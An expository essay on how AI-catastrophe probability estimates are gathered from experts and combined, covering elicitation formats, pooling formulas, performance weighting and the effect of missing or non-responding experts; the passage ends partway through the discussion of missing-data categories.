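# Missing Experts and the Combination of Judgments in Estimates of Catastrophic AI Risk

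## How groups of experts put a probability on an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is a very large harm caused by artificial intelligence, such as an event that kills a tenth of humanity. Most published estimates of its probability come from researchers who question a group of people and combine the answers into a single number or distribution, called the combined estimate. But the people who answer are rarely exactly the people the researchers invited. Some never reply (nonresponse), some take part for a while and then stop (attrition), and sometimes a colleague or a language model answers in an expert's place. Any of this can shift the combined estimate even if nobody changes their mind, and the size of the shift depends partly on how the researchers gathered the answers.

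### Why the numbers come from people

Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe on the scale of a tenth of humanity by counting past cases, as an insurer can for house fires, because none has happened. A mathematical model does not solve this problem, because someone still has to supply the probabilities that go into it.

Ezra Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs several of the studies below. In an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he gave a practical reason for asking experts for probabilities despite the uncertainty. He argued that congressional hearings and policy workshops already assume these risks are big enough to matter, but participants rarely state the probability they start from. Published probabilities at least let people say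 whether they are more or less worried than the experts, and why. He compared them with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected predictions of inflation and growth since the 1960s. He also acknowledged that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so the figures could be too high or too low.

An analyst can score many economic forecasts, such as those for inflation, within a year or so and then give more weight to the forecasters who did well, but a forecast about 2100 can't be scored until then. Partly for this reason, the Forecasting Research Institute included short-range questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have a known outcome, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*,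 also from the institute, found that subject experts and practised forecasters did about equally well overall on those 38. The scores therefore give little reason to prefer one group, even though the two disagreed sharply about the long run. Very small probabilities are even harder to check, because an analyst would need millions of someone's "one in a million" forecasts to tell whether they were any good.

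The tournament's organisers tried a substitute, which they call intersubjective accuracy, and paid bonuses partly for predicting the other participants' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the people who were best at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. That is suggestive, but someone can predict the other participants' forecasts perfectly and still be wrong about the risk if the whole group is wrong.

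The studies below report medians or means across their participants because there is so little basis for giving some people's estimates more weight than others'. The results therefore depend a good deal on who took part.

### Five ways to ask, and where each loses people

The organisers of each study decide who counts as an expert. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, accepted anyone with a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role or one peer-reviewed paper. For the 2022 tournament, two analysts sorted applicants by publication record and work history, and a third helped to settle their disagreements. A superforecaster qualifies through an accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within about two years. The panel is everyone whose answers the organisers combine, whatever their backgrounds.

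The one-off survey takes the least effort. Experts receive a link by email and answer in one sitting. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) answered. Field asked how far they agreed with statements about AI risk, not for a probability. The AI Impacts surveys of conference authors use the same format but do ask for probabilities. Most of the people missing from such a survey never respond to the invitation. A smaller number may skip the one question about catastrophe and answer the rest.

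A Delphi study gives the same experts a questionnaire in repeated rounds. Between rounds, the organisers circulate the group's ratings and reasons without names so that experts can revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The task was demanding, with questions about 24 kinds of AI risk that covered the probability and severity of harm, who was most vulnerable and who should be responsible. Anonymity is meant to weaken conformity and deference to status, and repetition is meant to clear up disagreements that come only from misread definitions. But experts can drop out between rounds, and those who leave after the first leave behind ratings they made before seeing anyone else's reasons.

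*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) describes a persuasion tournament that ran in four stages from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants made forecasts and then argued about them in teams, with money for accuracy and for persuasive written reasons. One participant, commenting under the institute's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded from memory. People can leave such a contest at any stage, or stay enrolled but stop engaging. Disengagement is harder to see in the data than departure, because an old forecast looks the same as one its owner still stands behind.

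In a facilitated workshop, several experts meet in person or on a call, and a facilitator asks the questions, manages the discussion and records the estimates. *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?* (Cruickshank, 2018) notes that expert elicitation was traditionally done through face-to-face interviews. Some workshops follow a set script such as the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate privately, discuss, and estimate privately again before the organisers calculate a combined estimate. A workshop may well take less total time than a tournament, but it happens on a fixed date. A busy expert can complete a survey a week late, but one who can't attend a workshop misses both the discussion and the chance to give an estimate.

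The last method is the standing panel, whose members answer a new questionnaire, or wave, every so often over a long period. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs one on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, after waves on subjects such as robotics, security and AI timelines. A single wave takes far less effort than a tournament, but members have to keep answering new ones. Experts can therefore decline to join, skip a wave, or stop for good. If the median changes from one wave to the next, members may have changed their minds, or different members may have answered.

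### The headline figures

The most recent estimates come from LEAP's ninth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and from the Delphi study. The tournament figures date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and are now mainly of historical interest.

| Date | Group | Horizon | What counts as catastrophe | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
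| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | by 2100 | AI-related; over a tenth of the world's population dead within five years | median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if rapid |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | by 2030 | as above | median 0.08% if slow, 1% if rapid |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts, superforecasters, public | by 2050 | a smaller "major harm event": at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | medians 62%, 70%, 35% |
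| Late 2025 | 272 Delphi experts | late 2025 to late 2030 | for example more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion lost, through dangerous AI capabilities | mean 21.5%, business as usual |
| June–October 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | by 2100 | AI-caused; more than 10% of humanity dead within five years | median 2.13% |
| June–October 2022 | Tournament AI experts, superforecasters | by 2100 | human extinction caused by AI | medians 3%, 0.38% |

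The probabilities in the last column are not directly comparable because the studies set different thresholds for catastrophe. For the period to 2030, the Delphi experts' 21.5% is more than twenty times the 1% that LEAP experts gave even under a rapid-progress scenario. But LEAP's threshold for deaths is a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, which is about 800 times the Delphi threshold. A loss of $100 billion is enough to count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, while in LEAP it defines the smaller event, which experts think is more likely than not by 2050.

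The Delphi threshold also combines separate thresholds for deaths, money, and civilisation-scale damage to things such as privacy and democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues concede that these may not be equivalent (authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million) and that experts may have pictured different harms when they rated the same risk. They also warn that small changes to the scale's anchors could move individual risks across their 10% reference line, which 18 of the 24 risks reached under business as usual. Readers cannot add the 24 probabilities together because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

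LEAP's 2% and 10% are conditional on two different paces of AI progress. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Neither figure is the median expert's overall probability. "Business as usual" in the Delphi study is also a condition, under which governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new AI-specific safeguards.

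The two studies also summarise their panels differently. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. A few very worried members can therefore raise a panel's reported estimate much more in a study that uses means than in one that uses medians.

A subtler problem is that experts disagree about which catastrophes count as AI-related. In LEAP's rapid scenario, the median expert put an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. Those who attributed a large share of the total to AI argued that the technology is becoming involved in every route to disaster. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial, separate risks. Two people who expect much the same future could therefore give different probabilities of an AI catastrophe, because one would count a particular war or pandemic as AI-related and the other would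 not.

### Who is on the panel

Suppose every invited expert answers every question. The figure still depends heavily on whom the organisers invited. In the 2022 tournament the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, against 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. For extinction caused by AI the figures were 3% and 0.38%, a factor of about eight. (In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger recalled the AI figures as 6% and 1%, but those are the totals for all causes.)

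Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument neither side had materially moved the other. The institute then brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate about AI, who by Karger's account spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question. The worried group stood at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, and again there was very little convergence. Even the best short-term question they found, one that would resolve by 2030, could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. An organiser who recruits from one camp rather than the other can therefore change the estimate by a factor of 250, and discussion can't be relied on to correct it.

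Some of that disagreement is about timing. When asked about a broader set of bad AI outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. So the effect of choosing one group over another depends a lot on the question, and it can even reverse. For LEAP's smaller harm event by 2050, the superforecasters gave 70% and the experts 62%.

Expertise alone may not explain the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates in the tournament. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement treat existential risk as a priority.

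### How the organisers word the question

The wording of the question can change the estimate much more. The original tournament report includes a survey of 912 college graduates that the institute ran alongside the tournament. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance instead, and their median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

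However, the follow-up also gave respondents ten examples to compare with, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), so this design can't show how much of the drop came from the odds format and how much from the examples. A cleaner test would show people the same examples in both formats. It is also unclear which answer is closer to what the respondents believed. Asking for a percentage nudges people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, and listing odds as long as 1 in 10 million makes such odds seem like a normal answer.

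The experiment covered only the public, so it is unknown whether experts would swing like this. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, guessed that the effect on tournament participants was smaller because most of the experts arrived with considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. Another commenter pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large. Even a thousandth of the public's swing on AI extinction would be a 600-fold change, compared with an eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters on the same question. Any shift that missing experts cause has to be compared with both.

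## Rules for combining experts' probabilities

After collecting the experts' answers, the organisers have to choose a formula for combining them. Suppose seven experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%. The mean is 14.5%, the median is 5%, and the logarithmic pool, another common rule, gives 3.8%. The choice of formula alone can therefore change the combined estimate by a factor of almost four.

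There is no agreed way to choose a rule for combining experts' probabilities. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, reviewed the research on combining expert forecasts and found no established theory, so researchers mostly compare rules by their past accuracy. They also list missing predictions among the field's major challenges. Roger Cooke, who devised one of the best-known methods, doubts that the laws of probability will ever determine which rule to use. In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (2022), he compares the problem to designing a bicycle, which has to obey Newton's laws but doesn't follow from them.

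### The formulas

Write p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the probabilities that n experts give. The linear pool is their weighted arithmetic mean:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. With equal weights, the result is the ordinary average. On the seven-expert panel, the person who said 60% accounts for 8.6 of the average's 14.5 percentage points.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, or the point halfway between the middle two when there is an even number of answers. If the most worried expert said 99% instead of 60%, the median would stay at 5%.

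A trimmed mean is a compromise between those two. The organisers put the answers in order, drop the k lowest and the k highest, and average the rest:

p = (pₖ₊₁ + … + pₙ₋ₖ) / (n − 2k)

If they drop one answer from each end of the panel, they get 8.3%. If they drop two, they get 5.3%.

The logarithmic pool uses odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 25% is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.333. The organisers multiply the n odds together, take the nth root, and convert the result O back to a probability:

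O = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

p = O/(1 + O)

For the seven experts, O is 0.0394, or about 1 to 25, which is a probability of 3.8%. The rule is named for an equivalent method, averaging the logarithms of the odds. If some experts deserve more weight than others, the weights become exponents on their odds.

Extremizing is an extra step that usually follows the logarithmic pool. The organisers raise the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1, which pushes them further from even (1 to 1). Even odds don't change. With a = 1.5, the panel's probability falls from 3.8% to 0.8%.

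### Zeros and near-zeros

A single answer of 0% makes the logarithmic pool 0%, because the pool multiplies the experts' odds together and a probability of 0% means odds of 0. An answer of 100% makes the pool 100%, and if a panel contains both answers, the pool is undefined. If the least worried of the seven experts says 0% instead of 0.1%, the mean and the median stay at 14.5% and 5%, but the logarithmic pool falls from 3.8% to 0%.

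Very small answers have a weaker version of the same effect. If that expert says one in a million, the pooled probability is 1.4%, and if they say one in a billion, it is 0.5%. This is a problem for estimates of AI catastrophe because the combined estimate is sensitive to differences that nobody knows how to elicit reliably.

The organisers can replace zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on which number they pick. Replacing the zero with 1% gives a pooled probability of 5.2%, which is higher than if the expert had said 0.1%. Replacing it with one in a million gives 1.4%.

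### What the experts know in common

Which rule makes sense depends partly on where the disagreement comes from.

Suppose each expert has a different model of the world, exactly one model is right, and you think each is equally likely to be right. Then the equal-weight linear pool is the correct probability, by the law of total probability. These assumptions fit a panel whose members start from incompatible premises, for example about whether AI progress will stall. They fit less well if each expert has already heard the others' arguments and allowed for them.

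The main theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool is a property called external Bayesianity. If everyone agrees how strongly new evidence bears on the question, updating each expert's probability and then combining them gives the same result as combining them first and then updating. This is because the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same number.

With a linear pool the order can matter a great deal. Take two experts at 1% and 50%, and evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. If they update first, they move to about 9% and 91%, with a mean of 50%. If the organisers average first they get 25.5%, which the evidence then raises to 77%. (The mismatch arises because the weights stay fixed. If the evidence also changes how much you trust each expert, as it should when only one of them has the right model, the two orders agree again.)

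The logarithmic pool is also more sensitive to someone with inside knowledge. Suppose an outsider gives 10% and an insider gives 0.1%. If the insider's answer were ten times lower, the mean would only fall from 5.05% to about 5%, while the logarithmic pool would fall from 1.0% to 0.3%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the insider really knows something, but a drawback if the insider is merely overconfident.

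The median and the trimmed mean make the most sense when extreme answers are likely to be mistakes, such as typing errors or misread definitions. If an expert gives an extreme answer because they have noticed something the others haven't, these rules discard much of that information.

So far I've said nothing about combining pieces of evidence that different experts hold separately, and this is where extremizing comes in.

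If two experts start from even odds and each sees a different piece of evidence that divides the odds by four, each will say 20%. Someone who had seen both would have odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%. The mean, the median and the logarithmic pool all give 20%, while extremizing with a = 2 gives about 6%. But if both experts had seen the same evidence, 20% would be right, and extremizing would count that evidence twice.

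In this simple model, the correct value of a ranges from 1, when the experts share all their evidence, to n, when they share none. For AI experts who read the same papers, it is probably closer to 1 than to n, especially after a Delphi round or a tournament in which they read each other's reasons.

Sometimes no average of experts' probabilities gives the right answer. For example, three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look only at their own cards, and each says there is a 50% chance that the third will win. Any average of their estimates is also 50%. But a player with the king would have said 0%, so the third player must have it and is certain to win. To work this out, you have to know how the first two players arrived at their estimates.

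Another problem with extremizing for rare events is that even odds may be the wrong point to push away from. If the experts all start from a common baseline, their separate evidence should move the estimate away from that baseline. If the baseline is 1%, the seven experts' pooled estimate of 3.8% is evidence of a higher risk, and extremizing away from 1% with a = 1.5 raises the estimate to 7.2%. Extremizing away from even odds with the same a lowers it to 0.8%. The organisers would have to guess the baseline, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

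### How accurate the rules have been

Satopää and colleagues compared the rules in 2014 on 69 geopolitical questions, with about 1,300 forecasters. They scored the rules with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). The logarithmic pool beat both the mean and the median, and an extremized version did better still. The best value of a was between 1.161 and 3.921. On the seven-expert panel, values in that range would give probabilities from 2.3% down to about one in 320,000.

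A later analysis of 847 resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus found smaller differences. With more weight on recent forecasts, the Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.116 for the logarithmic pool, 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. Extremizing with a = 2.5 improved the Brier score very slightly but worsened a second score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Giving recent forecasts more weight mattered more than the choice of formula, and without it the logarithmic pool's Brier score worsened to 0.130.

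I don't think these results transfer well to catastrophes.

If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% adds only 0.0001 to the total Brier score, and a forecast of 0.01% adds practically nothing. A rule can therefore do well on hundreds of ordinary questions and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about something very unlikely.

### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts, one at 1% and the other at 10%. Someone who has no idea which expert to trust gets 5.5% from the mean and 3.2% from the logarithmic pool. The gap grows as the experts' answers spread out, and it became the main point of contention over *Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay that put the risk of an out-of-control AI permanently disempowering humanity at about 1.6%.

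The essay used a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least somewhat expert. It divided the route to catastrophe into six steps, following a model by Joseph Carlsmith, and respondents gave a probability for each step assuming the earlier ones had happened. One step, for example, was that a power-seeking AI would gain enough power to disempower nearly everyone. A simulation then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six together, repeating this 5,000 times. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used this technique in 2018 to estimate the chance that humanity is alone in the universe.

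Multiplication makes low answers count for more than high ones. Six steps at 60% each multiply to about 5%. If one of them is 10% instead, the product drops below 1%, and raising another to 100% only brings it up to 1.3%. About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, while roughly one in twenty was 50% or higher. Their arithmetic mean was 9.6%. The 1.6% came from the geometric mean of their odds, which is the same calculation as the logarithmic pool.

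The essay argued for that rule on the grounds that the arithmetic mean barely distinguishes 99% from 99.99%, although the second leaves a hundredth as much room for doubt. The geometric mean of odds reflects the difference. The essay also emphasised that no single figure was adequate, because the spread of results mattered more.

Critics objected that 1.6% wasn't a probability anyone should bet on. Suppose you win a game if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you think the two biases are equally likely. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and overall it is 25%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If the game pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, you gain $5 on average by playing, but you would turn it down if you thought your chance was 9%.

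The simulation's results lead to the same objection. In the simulation, 7.6% of the probability is on worlds where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the total, which is already more than 1.6%.

The essay's author replied that the preference for the geometric mean was a weak one, and that either average leaves out what a decision-maker needs to know. Suppose you buy a house with, on average, a 10% chance of fire each year, and a builder tells you that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise. It makes sense to find out who did the wiring, because you would want to sell the house in the first case and keep it in the second. That is a good reason to study the spread, but it doesn't justify the 1.6%. Until you find out, a fair insurance premium still has to be based on the arithmetic mean of the possible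 risks.

Another objection was that the random draws broke up each person's set of answers. Suppose one respondent gives 10% for all six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. A simulation that mixes their answers will usually combine some low ones with some high ones and get a tiny number, although neither respondent believes in that mixture. To check how much this mattered, the author multiplied each respondent's own answers together.

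| How the six answers were chosen | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| At random from different respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| All from the same respondent | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Mixing the answers lowered the results by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. (Some respondents skipped questions, so the rows wouldn't match exactly in any case.) The choice of average changed the results by a factor of 6 to 7.5. The lowest answers also had a large influence. Removing the top and bottom tenth of answers to each question raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%.

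The critics have the stronger argument about the final step. Once the simulation has produced a set of possible risks and a probability for each, the arithmetic mean gives the overall probability. How to combine the experts' answers before that is much less clear. One critic suggested using the geometric mean of odds to pool the answers for each step, and the arithmetic mean to average over the remaining uncertainty.

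Even the arithmetic mean of experts' probabilities can mislead when it is used to calculate another quantity. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance that an institution collapses at 10%, which implies an expected lifetime of 10 years, and another puts it at 0.1%, which implies 1,000 years. If the two are equally likely to be right, the expected lifetime is 505 years. But averaging the probabilities first gives 5.05% a year, which implies about 20 years. It is safer to calculate the quantity of interest from each expert's probability and then combine the results.

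### When experts give a range

In some studies, each expert gives a distribution, usually by stating a few percentiles. One expert might put the 5th and 95th percentiles for the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and 1%, and another might put them at 10% and 50%. The organisers can combine these distributions in two ways.

Averaging the two experts' probabilities gives a linear pool of their distributions. The pool has two humps, one mostly between 0.1% and 1% and the other mostly between 10% and 50%, with no more than 5% of the probability in the gap. Averaging the quantiles means taking the mean of the two 5th percentiles and the mean of the two 95th percentiles, which gives a single range from about 5% to 25.5%. The first expert considers much of that range far too high, and both experts consider the part below 10% unlikely.

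In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) regard averaging quantiles as a common and serious mistake. In their example, two experts give 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. The averaged range, 5 to 6, is as narrow as either original and overlaps neither. They also checked the central estimates from 49 studies against known answers. The average of the experts' medians had errors about 1.3 times as large as those of the median of the equally weighted linear pool.

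However, McAndrew and colleagues report a mathematical result that a linear pool of well-calibrated distributions is always too spread out. If the experts roughly agree about how uncertain the matter is and differ only through noise in where they centre their ranges, averaging quantiles keeps the width of a typical expert's range, which may be closer to the truth. But two AI experts whose ranges don't overlap are unlikely to differ only through noise. Their disagreement is the most important thing the organisers have learned, and it can't be seen in a range of 5% to 25.5%.

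If the organisers average every percentile rather than just two, the resulting distribution has the same mean as the linear pool, so someone who needs only a single betting probability would get the same number from either method.

### Weights from test questions

Unlike the rules so far, Cooke's classical model takes account of how good each expert is. Alongside the real questions, the analyst asks the experts a set of test questions, typically about ten, from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or will soon, but the experts don't. For each test question, the experts give percentiles, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th.

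The first score is for calibration, which Cooke also calls statistical accuracy. If an expert's percentiles are right, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above that. The analyst compares these expected shares p₁ to p₄ with the observed shares s₁ to s₄ over N questions:

r = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

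A larger r means a worse match. The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least that large if the expert's percentiles were right. The analyst gets it from a standard chi-square distribution. With ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain every true answer, split evenly around the medians, scores 0.55. If two true answers fall below the ranges and two above, the score is 0.10, and with three on each side it is 0.002.

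The second score, information, measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat background distribution. It doesn't depend on the true answers, so anyone can raise it by giving narrow ranges. Cooke guards against this by multiplying the two scores. Information scores on a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores can differ by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

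The product is the expert's weight in a linear pool, unless the calibration score is below a cut-off, in which case the weight is zero. Analysts often choose the cut-off that gives the combination the best score, and this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. On the seven-expert panel, the combined estimate could then be almost anything from 0.1% to 60%, depending on which experts did well on the test.

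Most of the evidence for performance weights comes from Cooke and his collaborators. Cooke reports that performance weights gave a better combined score than equal weights in 53 of 58 studies. This was an easy test, because the analysts set the weights using the same questions on which they scored the combinations. In a harder test, Cooke and colleagues set the weights on 80% of the test questions in each of 49 studies and scored the combinations on the rest. Performance weights scored better in 42. However, the gain came from narrower distributions. The average calibration score was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54).

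Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts' scores are just luck. If so, randomly shuffling the answers among the members of a panel should make little difference to the panel's scores. By chance alone, the real panel's average calibration should beat 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This is good evidence that some experts are better calibrated than others, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

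The weights for any one panel are less reliable than the method's overall record. Cooke says ten questions can separate experts only when the differences between them are large. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights on 560 subsets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight on at least one subset, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. McAndrew and colleagues, who reviewed a wider range of methods, describe more advanced weighting schemes as marginally better than a simple average.

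Weighting can't help much if no expert on the panel is well calibrated. In a five-expert study of antibiotic resistance in Spain, the weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.00004.

For AI catastrophe, the main obstacle is finding suitable test questions. Organisers can test a volcano panel on past eruptions, but there are no past AI catastrophes on which to test an AI panel. Cooke and colleagues suggest looking for measurements already made but not published. An organiser might ask experts for percentiles of an unreleased benchmark score, or of the number of security incidents at a company last year. Their answers would show whether they are overconfident about AI in general, but not whether someone who predicts benchmark scores well is also good at judging whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100.

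Supporters can fairly reply that Cooke's method has already informed estimates of distant or rare events, including future sea-level rise and tectonic hazards at sites for radioactive waste. But in those fields, the test questions are about the same physical systems as the target questions. Test questions may be less useful for weighting forecasters of AI risk. On the 2022 tournament's short-range questions, for instance, the experts and the superforecasters did not clearly differ in accuracy.

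Test questions also take time, which gives busy experts one more reason to decline or stop halfway. When Cooke and colleagues ran their shuffling test, they had to drop every expert who hadn't answered all the test questions.

### Agreeing on a distribution instead

The organisers can also skip the formula and ask the experts to agree on a distribution through discussion. Facilitators who use the SHELF protocol, for example, ask the experts what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion.

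Discussion lets experts use each other's reasons as well as their numbers. In the card game, the first two players only have to say "I don't have the king" for everyone to reach the right answer. Discussion can also show that two experts are relying on the same paper.

On the other hand, an agreed distribution depends on how the discussion went. A confident or senior member may sway the group, and someone who stays silent may disagree. If the organisers have seven separate answers, anyone can recalculate the estimate with another formula, but nobody can tell from the agreed distribution alone what it would have been without one of the participants. The group may also not agree at all. A group as divided as the Forecasting Research Institute's worried and sceptical participants could only have produced a single distribution by compromising, and a formula would at least have made clear how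 the compromise was reached.

Some organisers combine the two approaches, as in the IDEA protocol, where a formula still produces the final figure after the discussion.

### What recent AI risk studies use

Recent AI risk studies mostly use the simplest rules, with medians for the LEAP panel and means for the Delphi study. None of their headline figures uses a logarithmic pool, extremizing or weights based on experts' answers to test questions.

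A median is easy to interpret, since half of the panel gave a higher answer and half a lower one. Zeros and typing errors also have little effect on it. But if you think each expert is equally likely to be right, a mean is closer to the probability you should bet on. On the seven-expert panel, LEAP's rule would give 5% and the Delphi study's rule would give 14.5%.

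## How a missing expert shifts the combined estimate

If the most worried member of the seven-expert panel, who would have said 60%, never answers, the mean falls from 14.5% to 6.9% and the median from 5% to 3%, even though the other six experts haven't changed their estimates. The size of the shift depends on the formula used to combine the estimates and on what the missing expert would have said. Whether the organisers can correct for it depends mostly on why the expert is missing.

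### Ways of being missing

| Kind of absence | What the organisers still have |
|---|---|
| Never invited | Nothing, and often no idea who the person is |
| Invited but silent | A name and a public record, such as employer and publications |
| Skipped a question | The expert's answers to the other questions |
| Absent from a session | Perhaps a private estimate from beforehand, but none that reflects the discussion |
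| Gone after a round | An earlier estimate, made before the expert saw the later feedback |
| Present but making no effort | A full set of answers that may not be what the expert thinks |

A response rate leaves out people the organisers never invited, so a survey could hear from every author at a machine-learning conference and still miss the rest of the field. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median machine-learning researcher gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2057. A separate survey put an almost identical question to a broader group, and the medians were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. These forecasts are now dated, but they give an idea of how much the choice of whom to invite can shift an estimate.

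The response rate also depends on the denominator. Boel, Navarro-Compán and colleagues (2021), in *Two different invitation approaches for consecutive rounds of a Delphi survey*, asked patients and specialists which outcomes trials should measure for an inflammatory disease of the spine. In one half of the study, they invited people to a new round only if they had completed the previous one. Of the 95 people they invited to the third round, 86 completed it, a rate of 91%. But that half had started with 187 people, so the overall rate was 46%.

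An expert who misses one round may return for a later one. *Resolving Challenges in HIV Cure–Related Research* describes a Delphi panel in which 46 of 56 members completed the second round and 48 completed the third, so at least two people must have skipped the second round and come back for the third.

It is harder to classify an expert who receives the group's feedback and submits nothing new. The feedback may not have changed their mind, or they may never have opened the email. Many people do keep their first answer when asked again. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled a Harvard audience before and after a talk by Soares on the danger of AI. Of the 89 people whose answers they could match, 61% chose the same probability range both times. But those people all answered the second poll, so their result doesn't show that an expert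 who sends nothing has kept the same view. It is safer to record that expert's second estimate as missing unless they confirm the first.

In the other half of the study by Boel and colleagues, where people who missed a round were still invited to the next, 13 people skipped the first round and completed the second and third. They count towards the final result, but they had seen the group's scores before giving their own, so the organisers never got an independent estimate from them.

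An expert who writes "nobody can put a number on this" has returned the questionnaire without an estimate. The remark is worth keeping because it explains why the estimate is missing, though no pooling formula can use it. A low-effort response still includes a number, for example when an expert in a hurry copies the group's median into the second round.

### Why the reason matters

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to go missing. Statisticians now use three categories of missing data derived from his work. Here, Y is the probability an expert would give, X is what the organisers have recorded about that expert, and R is 1 if the expert's answer arrives and 0 if it doesn't.

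Answers are missing completely at random if everyone has the same chance of answering, whatever their X and Y:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1)

Experts would be missing at random if a faulty mail server lost a random tenth of the invitations to an AI risk survey. Organisers sometimes leave experts out deliberately, putting each question to a random half of the panel to keep the questionnaire short. On average, the mean of the answers then equals the mean the full panel would have given, although the two can differ widely in a small panel.

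Answers are missing at random if, among experts with the same X, the chance of answering doesn't depend on Y:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)

Answers that statisticians call "missing at random" can still bias the combined estimate. Suppose the organisers invite 100 academics, whose estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe would average 20%, and 100 company researchers, whose estimates would average 5%. The mean for all 200 would be 12.5%. If only 60 academics and 20 company researchers answer, and they are typical of their groups, the mean of the answers is 16.25%. But the organisers know which group each person belongs to, so they can recover 12.5% by weighting each group's average by the number invited.

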